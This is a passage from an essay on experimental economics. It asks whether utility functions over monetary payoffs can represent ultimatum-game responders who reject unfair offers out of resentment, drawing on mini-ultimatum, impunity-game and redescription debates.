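Castillo and colleagues then tested whether the responders' preferences were convex, as Andreoni and colleagues had assumed. If someone with convex preferences accepts 12 dollars out of 60, he must also accept 2 out of 10, because the smaller split lies on a straight line between the larger one and both players getting nothing. Every student who had rejected any offer failed this test, and 45 of the 52 had at least six violations.

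The simplest formulas, the Fehr-Schmidt function and linear spite, both imply that a responder insists on a fixed ratio between the two payoffs, whatever the sum. Their acceptance rules are therefore convex, at least for s up to 1, and nobody who rejected an offer followed either one without error. When a dollar for the responder cost the proposer a dollar, the highest rejected offer, among people who rejected any, averaged about 23% of $36 but only 19% of $60. A more flexible function of the two payoffs might allow for this difference, and the fact that many students came close to satisfying quasi-monotonicity suggests that one could.

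### Can these tests identify inequality aversion?

Dolgopolov and Freer tested two more specific theories. They define inequality aversion as utility that rises with the chooser's own payoff and falls with some measure of inequality. Increasing benevolence means that people will pay more for another person to receive a dollar when they themselves have more. They used data from two existing experiments in which people divided money. In one, 76 Berkeley students faced 50 budgets, and in the other, 89 members of the British public faced 11.

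Few people are perfectly consistent over 50 budgets. At most 16% of the Berkeley students satisfied GARP exactly, so Andreoni and Miller's figure of 90% is probably partly due to their shorter test. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina also found many violators with 41 budgets, but most of the violations disappeared when they assumed that people had reacted to less extreme prices than the real ones. Dolgopolov and Freer therefore counted people as passing if at least 90% of their choices fitted the theory. They tested the two specific theories only on people who had passed GARP by this standard.

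| Test | Berkeley students | Random choices | British public | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARP | 58 of 76 (76%) | under 1% | 81 of 89 (91%) | 20–31% |
| Inequality aversion | 32 of 58 (55%) | 0–7% | 51 of 81 (63%) | 1–10% |
| Increasing benevolence | 12 of 58 (21%) | under 1% | 69 of 81 (85%) | 14–34% |

The ranges reflect two ways of simulating random choices, one that spreads them evenly along each budget and one that imitates how participants divided their money overall. Neither theory fits everyone, and the proportions they fit differ between the two groups.

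Dolgopolov and Freer prove that, on these budgets, a person passes the inequality-aversion test exactly when they satisfy GARP and never give away more than they keep. Selfish and spiteful people both do this, so the inequality-aversion figures of 55% and 63% include anyone who consistently kept everything, whatever they thought of inequality.

They also tested responders, combining Castillo and colleagues' data with a second group from Texas A&M University, 123 people in all. To pass, a responder who accepted an offer also had to accept any other that gave him at least as much with no more inequality. When inequality was measured as the gap in dollars, 45% passed without error, and 87% passed when errors in up to 5% of their decisions were allowed. When it was measured as the difference from an equal share, the figures were 42% and 82%. With the same allowance for errors, fewer than 5% of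 random responders passed either test.

Exactly 100 people passed both versions, so the experiment could hardly distinguish the two measures. The dollar version also couldn't reliably distinguish inequality aversion from spite, because a linearly spiteful responder with an s of 0.5 or less would pass it too.

### What happens when conduct changes

Andreoni and Miller write utility as a function of the two payoffs and a third term, γ, which stands for everything else about the situation, such as the rules and how anonymous the players are. Their experiment holds γ fixed and shows that most people's choices are consistent for that one value. They leave the question of how preferences shift when γ changes to later work.

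Suppose the man with the two budgets picked (2, 4) when the other person had just done him a favour and (4, 2) when that person had just insulted him. Each choice is consistent by itself. If an analyst pools them and records only the prices and payoffs, the man's CCEI is 0.8, the same as if he had made those two choices because he wasn't paying attention.

In an ordinary ultimatum game, the sum is fixed and a lower offer is usually ruder, so rudeness and payoffs change together. A function of the payoffs alone can therefore fit a purely resentful responder's refusals perfectly. The nine games of Castillo and colleagues weaken this connection, because the price of giving affects how generous the proposer could have been. Nearly all the students had a clear cut-off for refusing offers within each game, and the failures of convexity appeared between games. These failures might be due to differences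 in the sums or in how rude the same split seemed.

Comparing two of these experiments gives a better idea of how much the proposer's conduct might matter. In the convex ultimatum game, proposers offered 12% or less of each quarter 33 times, and responders shrank the sum to nothing 24 of those times. On Andreoni and Miller's steepest upward-sloping budget, the experimenters set the split and gave the choosing students only 7%. The students could shrink the sum in much the same way, but only one of 34 reduced it to nothing. They also had more to lose, $1 rather than 30 cents or less, and a few stubborn responders could account for many of the 24 refusals. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many refusals depend on who chose the split, and testing consistency within either experiment alone would not have revealed this.

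## Why does resentment defeat a utility function over payoffs?

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, ran four mini-ultimatum games, in which the proposer chooses between only two splits. They kept one split the same across the games and varied the other.

One of the splits is always 8/2, which means 8 for the proposer and 2 for the responder. The other is 5/5, 2/8, 8/2 again or 10/0, depending on the game. The responder knows what the alternative was when he accepts or rejects the split she picks. These are the figures usually quoted for how often responders rejected 8/2:

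| The proposer's alternative | Rejections of 8/2 |
|---|---|
| 5/5 | about 44% |
| 2/8 | about 27% |
| 8/2 again | about 18% |
| 10/0 | about 9% |

Responders rejected 8/2 most often when the proposer could have split the money equally. Fewer responders rejected it when her alternative was 2/8, and she could have treated them better only by taking the small share herself. In the third game she had no real choice, and in the fourth 8/2 was the kinder of her two options.

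### The contradiction

Let u(own, other) be any utility function of the two payoffs, with the responder's own payoff first. Once the proposer has picked 8/2, he chooses between (2, 8) and (0, 0), whichever game they are playing. Suppose he rejects 8/2 when she could have picked 5/5, but accepts it when she could have picked 10/0. To represent the rejection, the function needs

u(0, 0) > u(2, 8)

and to represent the acceptance, it needs

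u(2, 8) > u(0, 0)

No function can satisfy both.

The only exception is a responder who is exactly indifferent between the two outcomes, because either choice is then consistent with the function. But if he likes money at all, one more cent for him, with her share unchanged, should make him accept in all four games. An indifferent responder also has no reason to reject more often in one game than in another.

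This proof assumes nothing about the shape of u. The function doesn't have to increase with money, and the preferences it represents don't have to be convex. The proof also doesn't need quasi-monotonicity, the assumption that Castillo and colleagues added, because the responder here sees the same offer more than once.

Linear spite and the Fehr-Schmidt function are therefore just two of the utility functions that fail. A spiteful responder rejects 8/2 in all four games if s is above 0.25 and accepts it in all four if s is lower. An inequity-averse responder does the same, with the threshold at an α of 1/3. If the same people play every game, anyone who follows either function and rejects 8/2 in any game must also reject it in the 10/0 game, so these people can make up at most 9% of responders.

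The amounts still matter, though. A proposer who has to offer 8/2 shows no ill will by offering it, yet about 18% of responders rejected it. Falk and colleagues conclude that a model has to include both intentions and preferences about the distribution of money to fit the data. Their companion paper, *Reasons for Conflict* (2003), reports that feelings of spite may also contribute to conflict in bargaining.

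### Whose options changed

The café customer who switched from tea to coffee when the juice ran out was also inconsistent, but her menu had changed. If we describe options only by their payoffs, a responder who changes his choice between these games is choosing differently from the same menu. Unless he is indifferent between the options, he has no choice function over payoffs.

Condition alpha can't detect this problem because it applies only when the chooser's own menu shrinks. The 5/5 split was on the proposer's menu, not the responder's, so replacing it with 10/0 removes none of his options. She had turned down 5/5 before he chose, and his choice depends on that history, particularly on what another person could have done.

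This is why Falk and colleagues think the result casts doubt on economists' practice of defining an action's utility by its consequences alone. An analyst could restore consistency by treating 2 from someone who could have given 5 and 2 from someone who could have given nothing as different outcomes, but the utility function would then no longer be a function over payoffs.

### Do individual people switch?

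The percentages in the table are averages, but the contradiction has to occur within one person's choices. If the same hundred people play two games, and 44 reject 8/2 in one but only 9 reject it in the other, at least 35 of them must have switched. We can't tell from the averages who they are or whether they were following any rule.

Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin (2012), in *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game*, provide better evidence about individuals. They asked 70 students in Zurich to respond to 24 offers in mini-ultimatum games. Six of the offers were 8/2, and the split the proposer had passed over was 8/5, 6/4, 5/5, 5/3, 4/6 or 2/8. The students saw the offers in random order, never two from the same game in a row. The experimenters paid each student for one randomly selected game as a responder, so any decision could affect the student's pay.

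A statistical model sorted the students into four groups:

| Students | How they responded |
|---|---|
| 30 | accepted every offer |
| 6 | rejected 8/2 almost every time, whatever the alternative |
| 21 | rejected 8/2 or accepted it depending on the alternative |
| 13 | rejected many kinds of offer, with no clear pattern |

A utility function over payoffs fits the first two groups well. The 30 students could be selfish, and the 6 could be spiteful or inequity-averse. The 6 are about 9% of the sample, which happens to match the upper limit from the experiment by Falk and colleagues. But the function does not fit the 21 students who make up just over half of the 40 outside the selfish group.

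The rule the 21 were following is less clear. In all six games, the proposer could have given the responder more than 2, so someone who rejected 8/2 whenever a better offer was possible would have rejected it every time. These students rejected it only about 40% of the time. Perhaps they cared about how much the better option would have cost the proposer. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that some responders ask themselves whether they would have made the same offer in the proposer's place. The 21 rejected 8/2 in 46% of cases when their own choices as dividers suggested they would have picked the other split, and in 30% of cases when those choices suggested they would have picked 8/2. Such a rule would help explain why people accept 8/2 more readily when the alternative is 2/8 than when it is 5/5. However, the comparison rests on only 126 decisions, and some of the variation may be inconsistency.

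The experiment is also evidence that both the amounts and the proposer's alternatives matter. Across all 70 students, the rejection rate was 30% when the responder got less than the proposer and also less than he would have got from the other split. It was 5% or 6% when just one of these was true. The jump to 30% overstates how strongly the two motives combine, because the offers that met both conditions were all 8/2, while those that gave the responder less than the proposer but more than the other split included much less unequal ones, such as 8/5 and 6/4.

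### Could people just be choosing with noise?

A defender of utility over payoffs might reply that real people make mistakes. Perhaps each responder has a fixed utility function but doesn't always pick the outcome with the higher value. Economists represent this with a random utility model, which adds a random error to the value of each option. The chance that he rejects 8/2 is then

P(reject) = P(u(0, 0) + e₀ > u(2, 8) + e₁)

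where e₀ and e₁ are the errors. Nothing in this expression refers to the proposer's alternative. If the errors follow the same distribution in every game, the model predicts the same rejection rate in every game, whatever that rate is. It therefore explains why someone might reject 8/2 on one occasion and accept it on another, but not why rejections are more common when the proposer could have picked 5/5.

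The same is true if people have different utility functions. Some people may prefer to reject 8/2 and others may not, but the share who do is the same in all four games. If different people played each game, the rejection rates would differ only because of chance in who was assigned to which game.

Güth and Kocher consider a more sophisticated version, in which people are more likely to make mistakes that cost them less. This could explain why responders reject offers of 1 dollar more often than offers of 4 dollars, although they doubt it could explain how often responders reject substantial but unfair offers. This version doesn't help here, because rejecting 8/2 costs the responder 2 in every game.

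It is hard to believe that the rejection rates differ because the errors are larger in some games than in others. In the logit, the most common version of the model, the rejection rate is 1/(1 + eᴰ), where D is the advantage of accepting divided by the size of the errors. A rejection rate of 44% requires a D of about 0.24, and a rate of 9% requires a D of about 2.3. With a fixed utility function, the errors would have to be almost ten times as large when the alternative is 5/5 as when it is 10/0, even though the responder is choosing between the same two outcomes.

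The group averages alone can't quite rule out a fixed utility function over payoffs with errors of different sizes, however, since all four rejection rates are below 50%. Larger errors push a rejection rate towards 50% but never past it. Giving the same person each game many times would be a decisive test. If he rejected 8/2 most of the time in one game and accepted it most of the time in another, no such function could fit his choices.

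A more modest defence gives up on exact representation. In *Economic Theory and Experimental Economics* (2004), Larry Samuelson (not Paul Samuelson, who began revealed preference theory) points out that every theory has to neglect something. He thinks a case where the Fehr-Schmidt function fails is not by itself a reason to reject it, because its predictions are clear and economists can easily apply it to new situations. He also warns that the more an idea of fairness depends on context, the less useful it is as part of a theory.

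It is therefore reasonable to keep using the function for ordinary ultimatum games, where lower offers are usually also ruder. But any fixed function of payoffs has to predict the same rejection rate in all four mini-ultimatum games. The best single prediction is about 25%, while the actual rates range from 9% to 44%. The function misses this variation between games, which we need to tell resentment from spite.

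### Offers that nobody chose

The mini-ultimatum games leave some doubt about why responders reject offers. A responder who could have had 5 may reject 2 out of disappointment, without resenting the proposer. One way to check is to take the choice of offer away from the proposer.

Sally Blount's 1995 study, *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, varied how the split in an ultimatum game was decided. The proposer chose it as usual in one condition, a disinterested third person chose it in another, and a roulette wheel determined it in a third. According to Knowt's study notes, *The Ultimatum Game*, the minimum that responders would accept out of $10 averaged $2.91 when the proposer chose, $2.08 when the third person chose and $1.20 when the wheel determined the split.

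If a linearly spiteful responder accepts no less than m dollars out of 10, his s is m/(10 − m). To have exactly these minimums, he would need an s of 0.41 when the proposer chose the split, 0.26 when the third person did and 0.14 when the wheel did. His dislike of the other player's gain would therefore not be fixed, because it would about triple depending on who or what chose the split.

The middle figure is harder to interpret. When a third person chooses the split, rejecting it takes money from the other player, who did nothing wrong, and costs the third person nothing. So if responders demand more in this condition than when a wheel sets the split, they can't simply be retaliating against whoever treated them badly. They may object to taking part in a deal that someone deliberately made unfair. The $1.20 minimum in the wheel condition is also well above zero, so there may be some spite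 or inequity aversion even when nobody is to blame.

The experiment was small, but later work with computer opponents points in the same direction. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* notes that rejection rates are significantly lower when responders believe they are playing against a computer. In the three studies in *Fairness is based on quality not just quantity*, with 1,303 participants in all, people sometimes rejected exactly half the money because of the coins it came in, for example when they would get 200 five-cent coins and the other player would get five two-dollar coins.

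Some responders rejected an offer of 10 dollars in the form of 200 five-cent coins. The Fehr-Schmidt function predicts that they would accept, since each player would receive 10 dollars. The inconvenience of carrying 200 coins doesn't fully explain the rejections, because responders were less likely to reject the coins when the other player also had to take 200 five-cent coins. An analyst could count the quality of the coins as part of the payoff and say that the responder dislikes getting worse coins than the other player. But this wouldn't explain why people rejected the worse coins more often when the proposal came from a human than when it came from a computer, since the coins were the same in both cases.

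### Refusing to take money when it hurts nobody else

Resentment could still have a practical purpose. A responder who rejects 2 dollars to teach the proposer a lesson may be trying to change how she treats people in future. In that case, the analyst has left some of the consequences out of the payoffs.

Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999), in *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*, tested whether responders reject unequal offers to teach proposers to make fairer ones. They didn't tell proposers how responders had reacted to unequal offers, so proposers couldn't learn from a rejection. Rejection rates were lower than in a control group where proposers found out, so teaching does seem to be one motive. But they remained high, which Abbink and colleagues attribute to resistance to unfairness.

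Anger is an obvious candidate for what remains. In *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* (1996), Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan argued that responders' anger explains their rejections better than their judgement that an offer is unfair. A responder can think an offer is unfair and still take the money, but he is more likely to get angry and refuse when he can hold the proposer responsible. (The spite in their title is closer to what we have been calling resentment, since it is a reaction to how the proposer behaved.) Reports of anger only suggest that anger causes rejections, because a person who has decided to turn down money may describe himself as angry to make sense of his decision. But anger would explain why the proposer's alternatives matter, and a person can refuse out of anger even if refusing achieves nothing.

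The impunity game, where refusing leaves the proposer's share untouched, tests whether people will refuse when it achieves almost nothing. If she offers 2 out of 10, the responder chooses between (2, 8) and (0, 8). For a spiteful responder, the two utilities are

accept: 2 − 8s

reject: 0 − 8s

Accepting is better by 2, however large s is. He hates her 8 dollars just as much either way. An inequity-averse responder is 6 behind if he accepts and 8 behind if he rejects, so his utilities are

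accept: 2 − 6α

reject: 0 − 8α

Accepting is better by 2 + 2α, so the more he minds being behind, the more reason he has to take the money. In reciprocity models, the proposer's conduct changes how much he cares about her payoff. That makes no difference here, because she gets 8 dollars whether he accepts or rejects, and any weight he puts on it cancels out.

Yet Yamagishi and colleagues (2009), in *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment*, found that 30–40% of responders rejected unfair offers in the impunity game, compared with 60–70% in the standard ultimatum game. Some responders might have refused to show the proposer their anger, so the researchers also ran a private version in which refusing could not communicate it. A similar proportion still refused.

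*Rejection of unfair offers can be driven by negative emotions* describes a follow-up that found rejection rates significantly above zero in private, but significantly higher in public. The two studies' results differ on how much an audience matters, but in both, some people refused without one. These refusals are compatible with the finding in *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* that impunity minimised rejections. If the rates in the 2009 experiments are typical, about half of the refusals disappear when refusing no longer hurts the proposer. Spite, inequity aversion or a wish to punish could explain that half, but none of them can explain the rest.

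A utility function with u(0, 8) above u(2, 8) can represent the refusal in the impunity game, so the refusal alone does not produce the kind of contradiction found in the mini-ultimatum games. But a person with this function would rather have nothing than 2 dollars whenever someone else has 8, even if he found the 2 dollars in the street. Someone who picks up the money in the street but refuses it from the proposer makes opposite choices between the same two pairs of payoffs, and no utility function over payoffs can represent both choices.

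## Does redescribing the outcomes rescue the utility function?

A man who picks up 2 dollars in the street but refuses 2 dollars from a proposer contradicts himself only if the two outcomes are the same. A defender of utility theory can argue that they differ by using redescription, which means counting one payoff as two outcomes when the circumstances differ. In the mini-ultimatum games, the responder gets "2 after an insult" if the proposer could have offered 5, and "2 when nothing better could be offered" if her only alternative was to keep all 10.

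Suppose he refuses the first and accepts the second. These numbers represent both choices:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| 2 when nothing better could be offered | 2 |
| nothing for either player | 0 |
| 2 after an insult | −1 |

The contradiction arose because u(2, 8) had to be both above and below u(0, 0). Redescription removes it by splitting (2, 8) into two outcomes, each with its own utility. A utility function can represent a spiteful man's choices without this change.

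Game theory has always allowed outcomes to be described by more than their monetary payoffs. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) defines players' preferences over "plays", which are complete routes through the game from the first move to the last. Two plays that end with the same money can therefore have different utilities. Weibull remarks that someone might not want money if it was stolen, or if it came from a person who had harmed somebody else.

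He gives the example of a proposer who can offer either half of a sum or 10% of it, and a responder who can reject only the 10%. Suppose the responder prefers the equal split to rejecting the 10%, and prefers rejecting the 10% to accepting it. A proposer who knows this will offer half, because the responder would reject the 10% and leave her with nothing. Early experimenters took equal offers as evidence against the standard solution, in which players reason backwards from the last move. But that solution predicts an equal offer when the responder has these preferences.

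In *A theory of reciprocity*, Falk and Fischbacher (2006) present a formal model in which people reward kind actions and punish unkind ones, judging kindness by both an action's consequences and the intentions behind it. Adding intentions in this way extends utility theory without overturning it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) explain that the proposer's alternatives matter so much because nobody can hold a person responsible for an action, or attribute an unfair intention to it, if that person had no alternative.

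### Which differences count?

Redescription is easy to abuse, as the philosopher John Broome shows with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, so no utility function over the three options fits them. But Maurice says that staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. If we treat "home instead of Rome" and "home instead of mountaineering" as different outcomes, the cycle disappears. He ranks home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering last.

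Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains why this worried Broome. If Maurice may always divide an outcome in two, he can make any preferences consistent, so requiring consistency rules nothing out. Broome proposes counting two outcomes as distinct if and only if some difference between them would justify preferring one to the other. He also considers letting people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but requiring them to be indifferent between two outcomes unless the difference justifies a preference.

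The rule seems to allow the description "2 after an insult", because it is reasonable to care how the proposer regards the responder, and the offer shows this only if the proposer could have made a better one. Both versions of the rule exclude "2 on a Tuesday", so a responder who refuses 2 dollars on Tuesdays but takes it on Wednesdays, with everything else the same, is inconsistent.

To apply the rule, someone has to decide which preferences are rational. Followers of David Hume think a preference can be irrational only if it conflicts with other preferences or rests on a false belief, so they can't accept a rule that forbids preferring Wednesday's 2 dollars to Tuesday's. Broome concludes that, for them, consistency places no limit on the preferences that guide people's choices.

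Mamou disagrees. He argues that decision theory presupposes a description that captures everything relevant to the chooser, and that it provides no test of whether that description is legitimate. His view is more useful if the aim is to represent choices rather than approve of them. Someone who really feels insulted by offers made on Tuesdays is strange, but no stranger than Border's person who fears odd numbers, and a utility function can easily represent that person's choices.

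We would still need evidence, besides the refusals themselves, that Tuesdays matter to him. The philosopher James Dreier suggests asking about choices that can't arise, such as whether Maurice would prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. Maurice can't face this choice because once mountaineering is available, staying home becomes "home instead of mountaineering". If he says yes, Dreier thinks his explanation is sincere.

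Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's, but she may fail Dreier's test, because nothing in her story implies that she would prefer staying at home to skiing. Answers to the test's questions can be evidence of what someone cares about, but they don't determine which outcomes the analyst should distinguish.

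### Functions that fit everything

A utility function can assign 1 to the complete history of what a person did and the circumstances in which they did it, and 0 to every other possible history. Every choice the person made then maximised their utility, because any other choice would have produced a different history, with a utility of 0.

This function fits the resentful responder, but a function built the same way would have fitted him equally well if he had welcomed insults and refused everything else, or decided by tossing a coin. Nobody can write the function down until he has chosen, so it can't predict his choices.

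A less extreme version adds only the menu to each option's description. Instead of an apple, the chooser gets "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu point out in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality* (2009) that nobody can then violate the weak axiom or condition alpha. Two different menus never have an option in common, so a choice from one can't conflict with a choice from the other.

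They also show how to avoid this. For each option, the analyst first specifies when choosing it from one menu counts as the same as choosing it from another. If it always counts as the same, the result is the ordinary theory, and if it never does, every pattern of choices is consistent. In between, some patterns are still inconsistent. The proof takes these judgements as given, so the analyst can't adjust them to fit the choices.

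The four mini-ultimatum games show how much depends on these judgements. A responder can accept or reject 8/2 in each game, which makes 16 possible patterns. Ignoring ties, a utility function allows the following number of them, depending on what distinguishes one "2" from another:

| What distinguishes one "2" from another | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Whether the proposer could have offered more than 2 | 4 |
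| How unkind the offer was, on a ranking of the games fixed in advance | 5 |
| Which of the four games it was | 16 |

In the third row, the responder can accept all four offers, or reject only the most unkind, the two most unkind, the three most unkind, or all four.

The second row's seemingly natural definition of an insult doesn't fit the data. It treats the 5/5 and 2/8 games alike because the proposer could have offered more than 2 in both, but responders rejected 8/2 more often in the 5/5 game. The analyst could split "2 after an insult" into two outcomes, but the other two games also had different rejection rates, so the analyst would have to split the remaining outcome too. Each game would then have its own outcome, and the function would allow all 16 patterns.

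The ranking does better. If the 8/2 offer is most unkind when the alternative is 5/5, followed by 2/8, 8/2 and 10/0, the ranking matches the order of the rejection rates and still rules out 11 of the 16 possible patterns of acceptance and rejection. For example, it rules out accepting 8/2 when the alternative is 5/5 but rejecting it when the alternative is 10/0. But the ranking rules out patterns only if the analyst fixes it before looking at the choices, because some ranking will fit whatever one person does in the four games.

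The triviality objection defeats unlimited redescription, but not redescription where we decide in advance which differences between outcomes count. Even Ken Binmore, a game theorist who defends revealed preference, accepts that any behaviour in a finite game where players see every move is compatible with reasoning backwards from the end of the game "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event."

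### Can we judge consistency without knowing the motive?

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argued that no condition on choices alone is compelling, not even condition alpha. Baccelli (2013), in *Le comportement et le concept de choix*, examines Sen's examples. In one, a polite guest takes nothing when the basket holds a single apple, but takes that same apple if there is a second one. In another, someone accepts an invitation to tea from a slight acquaintance, but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice between tea and cocaine.

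Both people violate condition alpha. The guest takes an apple when the basket holds two, but leaves that same apple when it is the only one. The second person stays away when the options are tea, cocaine and staying away, but goes to tea when cocaine is not an option. Neither seems irrational once we know their reasons.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a case closer to resentment. A man reads the government's newspaper when several papers are on sale. The government then bans every paper except its own and one fairly friendly to it. In protest at this limit on his choice, he stops reading newspapers altogether, including the one he would otherwise have chosen.

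They also find an important difference between Sen's two examples. The guest's rule is not to take the last apple, and nobody can state it without mentioning what else is in the basket. The second person's rule is to avoid people who use drugs, which doesn't refer to a menu. The offer of cocaine only gives that person information about the acquaintance.

The responder could resent what the proposer did, or he could resent greedy people. The other offer she could have made is part of what he objects to in the first case, but only a clue to what she is like in the second. So if he resents greedy people and already knew from her past behaviour that she was greedy, he should refuse her 2 dollars even when she couldn't have offered more. An analyst who writes "2 after an insult" has to decide which kind of resentment it means, because the two predict different refusals.

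Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that redescription can remove the inconsistency from all of these examples, but they think this supports Sen. An analyst can describe the apple properly only if they already know which manners the guest cares about. When someone fails a consistency test, either their choices are incoherent or the analyst has described the options wrongly, and the analyst can't tell which from the choices alone. An economist can say only that the choices are incoherent if the description includes everything the person cares about.

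Baccelli doubts the claim in Sen's article that every consistency condition has reasonable exceptions. He thinks the examples strengthen Sen's separate claim that we can't apply such a condition without assuming something about the chooser's preferences.

He argues that the tea example depends on when the person learns that their acquaintance offers people cocaine. Once they know this, they would presumably refuse even if invited only for tea, so choices made with all the relevant information satisfy condition alpha.

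Baccelli discusses a greedy but polite guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If we describe the options as physical slices, his choices repeatedly violate condition alpha, because he switches to a smaller slice when we remove the largest. His choices satisfy the condition if we describe the slices by rank, since he always takes the second-largest. The rank description isn't trivial, because some choices would still violate condition alpha under it, such as taking the third-largest of five slices but the second-largest of three.

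But suppose the guest has a twin who makes the same choices and has the same beliefs, and doesn't care about manners. The twin's choices are incoherent, and the twin differs from the guest only in what they want. Baccelli concludes that preferences help determine what the options are, before anyone can ask whether the choices are consistent.

Two responders could make the same choices for different reasons. Suppose both refuse 2 dollars when the proposer could have offered 5, but accept it when she couldn't have offered more. One resents unfair treatment, while the other cares only about the amounts and is choosing erratically. The same utility function fits both, but it describes only the resentful responder's motives. Sen is therefore right that choices alone can't justify the redescription. The analyst can still use it if there is other evidence of resentment, such as what people say about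 the offer or how they behave in other games.

Binmore replies to Sen that when a consistency test fails, the analyst should first ask whether the problem has been modelled adequately. Lehtinen (2011) argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that this gives up the original aim of revealed preference theory, since nobody could correct the description of the apple without knowing something about etiquette. He also warns against asking about motives only after a test has failed.

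His example is a man who hates milk but dines with hosts who would be offended if he refused it. He forces down two glasses on his first visit and manages only one on his second. If the options are "milk" and "no milk", his choices are consistent, and an analyst would conclude that he likes milk, even though he never drinks it at home. Similarly, someone who refuses every low offer in ordinary ultimatum games never violates the weak axiom. An analyst who considers resentment only after a violation would probably record him as inequity-averse.

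### Outcomes that can't occur in every state

In *Has game theory been refuted?*, Guala (2006) argues that experiments have refuted game theory as people commonly understand it, and that theorists can't absorb every anomaly by refining the players' preferences. Reciprocity is a problem because the standard theory of choice under uncertainty needs outcomes that could occur in any circumstances, and "2 after an insult" can occur only after an insult.

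In Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a state is a way the world might be, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Carrying an umbrella, for example, keeps you dry if it rains and leaves you with a useless umbrella if it doesn't. Savage's axioms apply to every possible assignment of consequences to states, including constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. He uses constant acts to define when one consequence is better than another, and he infers people's probabilities from which states they would rather attach a given prize to.

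Suppose a responder doesn't know whether the proposer's alternative to 8/2 was 5/5 or 10/0. With these as the two states, one constant act would have to give him "2 from someone who could have offered 5" in both. That is logically impossible in the second state, where the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing.

The same problem arises in cases without resentment. If "an umbrella on a sunny day" is an outcome, a constant act would have to produce that outcome even when it rains. Lehtinen reports that Binmore handles the umbrella example by treating consequences as states of mind. That might help here, since a confused responder could feel insulted by someone who had no better offer to make. But the analyst would then be assigning utilities to feelings, which revealed preference theory was supposed to avoid.

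A better reply is that representing the responder's refusals doesn't require constant acts. In the mini-ultimatum games he knows what the proposer could have done, so he faces no uncertainty. Weibull points out that some analyses of games need only a ranking of the plays, not preferences over lotteries. If there are finitely many plays and the ranking is complete and transitive, a utility function can represent it.

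Even with uncertainty, the analyst can often use only possible acts. With the utilities from the beginning of this section, let p be the responder's probability that the proposer could have offered 5. The expected utility of accepting is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p, and the utility of refusing is 0, so he accepts if p is below 2/3. A real responder can make this choice, and an experimenter could test the prediction by telling him how likely each alternative was.

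The analyst loses some of the meaning of the utility numbers. Suppose we add 100 to the utility of every outcome that can follow an insult, whether he accepts or refuses. The expected utility of both options rises by 100p, so he still accepts at the same values of p. His decisions to accept or refuse offers therefore can't show whether he would rather have 2 dollars after an insult or 2 dollars without one. In Savage's theory, a comparison of two constant acts would show this, but those acts don't exist here.

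Guala's objection is therefore serious for anyone who wants a full theory of expected utility that includes insults among its outcomes. But it doesn't bring back the contradiction, and an ordinal utility function can still represent choices among known offers.

### Measuring an insult outside the game

The analyst inferred the utility of −1 for "2 after an insult" from the refusal it represents. To use that utility to explain the refusal as well, the analyst has to find it in some other way. Game theorists usually assume the payoffs, but Binmore holds that payoffs summarise what players would choose in simpler decisions, such as what Adam would do if he knew what Eve had already done.

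Lehtinen argues that choices in a game can't define the payoffs of that same game, because the players never choose among all the outcomes. He borrows an example from Daniel Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who then accepts or refuses. Darcy surely prefers acceptance to refusal, but no choice of his could reveal this, because the answer is up to her.

We could try offering a player the outcomes directly, outside the game, as Weibull imagines doing with his responder. The responder would choose either 10 dollars for himself and 90 for a passive stranger, or nothing for both. Weibull guesses that most people would take the 10 dollars, although many refuse it when a proposer has chosen to offer it. The money is the same, but without a proposer there is no insult. An experimenter can't give someone "2 dollars after an insult" unless somebody insults them, and then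 they are no longer outside the game.

Explaining a refusal doesn't require every comparison. The responder doesn't share Darcy's problem, because he controls whether the offer is accepted or refused and knows what the proposer has done. Researchers can observe his choice in one game and use it to predict his choice in another. For example, they could use some of the 24 decisions that each student made in the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues to estimate the utilities, and the rest to test them. This avoids circularity because the refusals being predicted aren't used to estimate the utilities.

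The missing comparison is between 2 dollars with an insult and 2 dollars without one. Weibull proposes asking people which play of the game they would prefer, even though they couldn't bring it about alone. If they aren't going to play the game, they have no reason to lie, but they may also have no reason to answer carefully. If they are going to play it and the proposer will see their answers, a responder could gain by pretending he would rather have nothing than a low offer.

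An experimenter could instead have two proposers each offer the responder 2 dollars, where only the first could have offered 5, and let him accept just one offer. This would be a real choice between the two outcomes, but it would also decide which proposer earned 8 dollars. He might pick the second proposer's offer simply to punish the first.

Weibull points out a further difficulty, which arises when people care about each other's attitudes. Suppose a younger brother wants the same things as his older brother, while the older brother wants different things. Each time the younger one adopts the older one's ranking of the outcomes, the older one changes it. No pair of rankings satisfies both, so there are no payoffs to measure. Weibull expects this kind of dependence to be rare in the situations that interest economists, but he thinks ultimatum games are among the worst cases. A responder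 may care whether the proposer is generous by nature, and the proposer may care what the responder is like.

Lehtinen thinks payoffs can be measured in principle, but only with a good deal of psychological knowledge, because the experimenter has to describe the outcomes as the player sees them. That is easy enough when the question is whether someone wants an umbrella in the rain, but much harder when they care whether they got something through another person's uncooperative choice. Measurement can therefore support a redescription that already has some psychological evidence behind it, but it can't replace that evidence.

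### Four tests of contrivance

Despite these objections, a utility function can include insults if the analyst accepts some limits. Four tests can help the analyst judge whether such a function is contrived.

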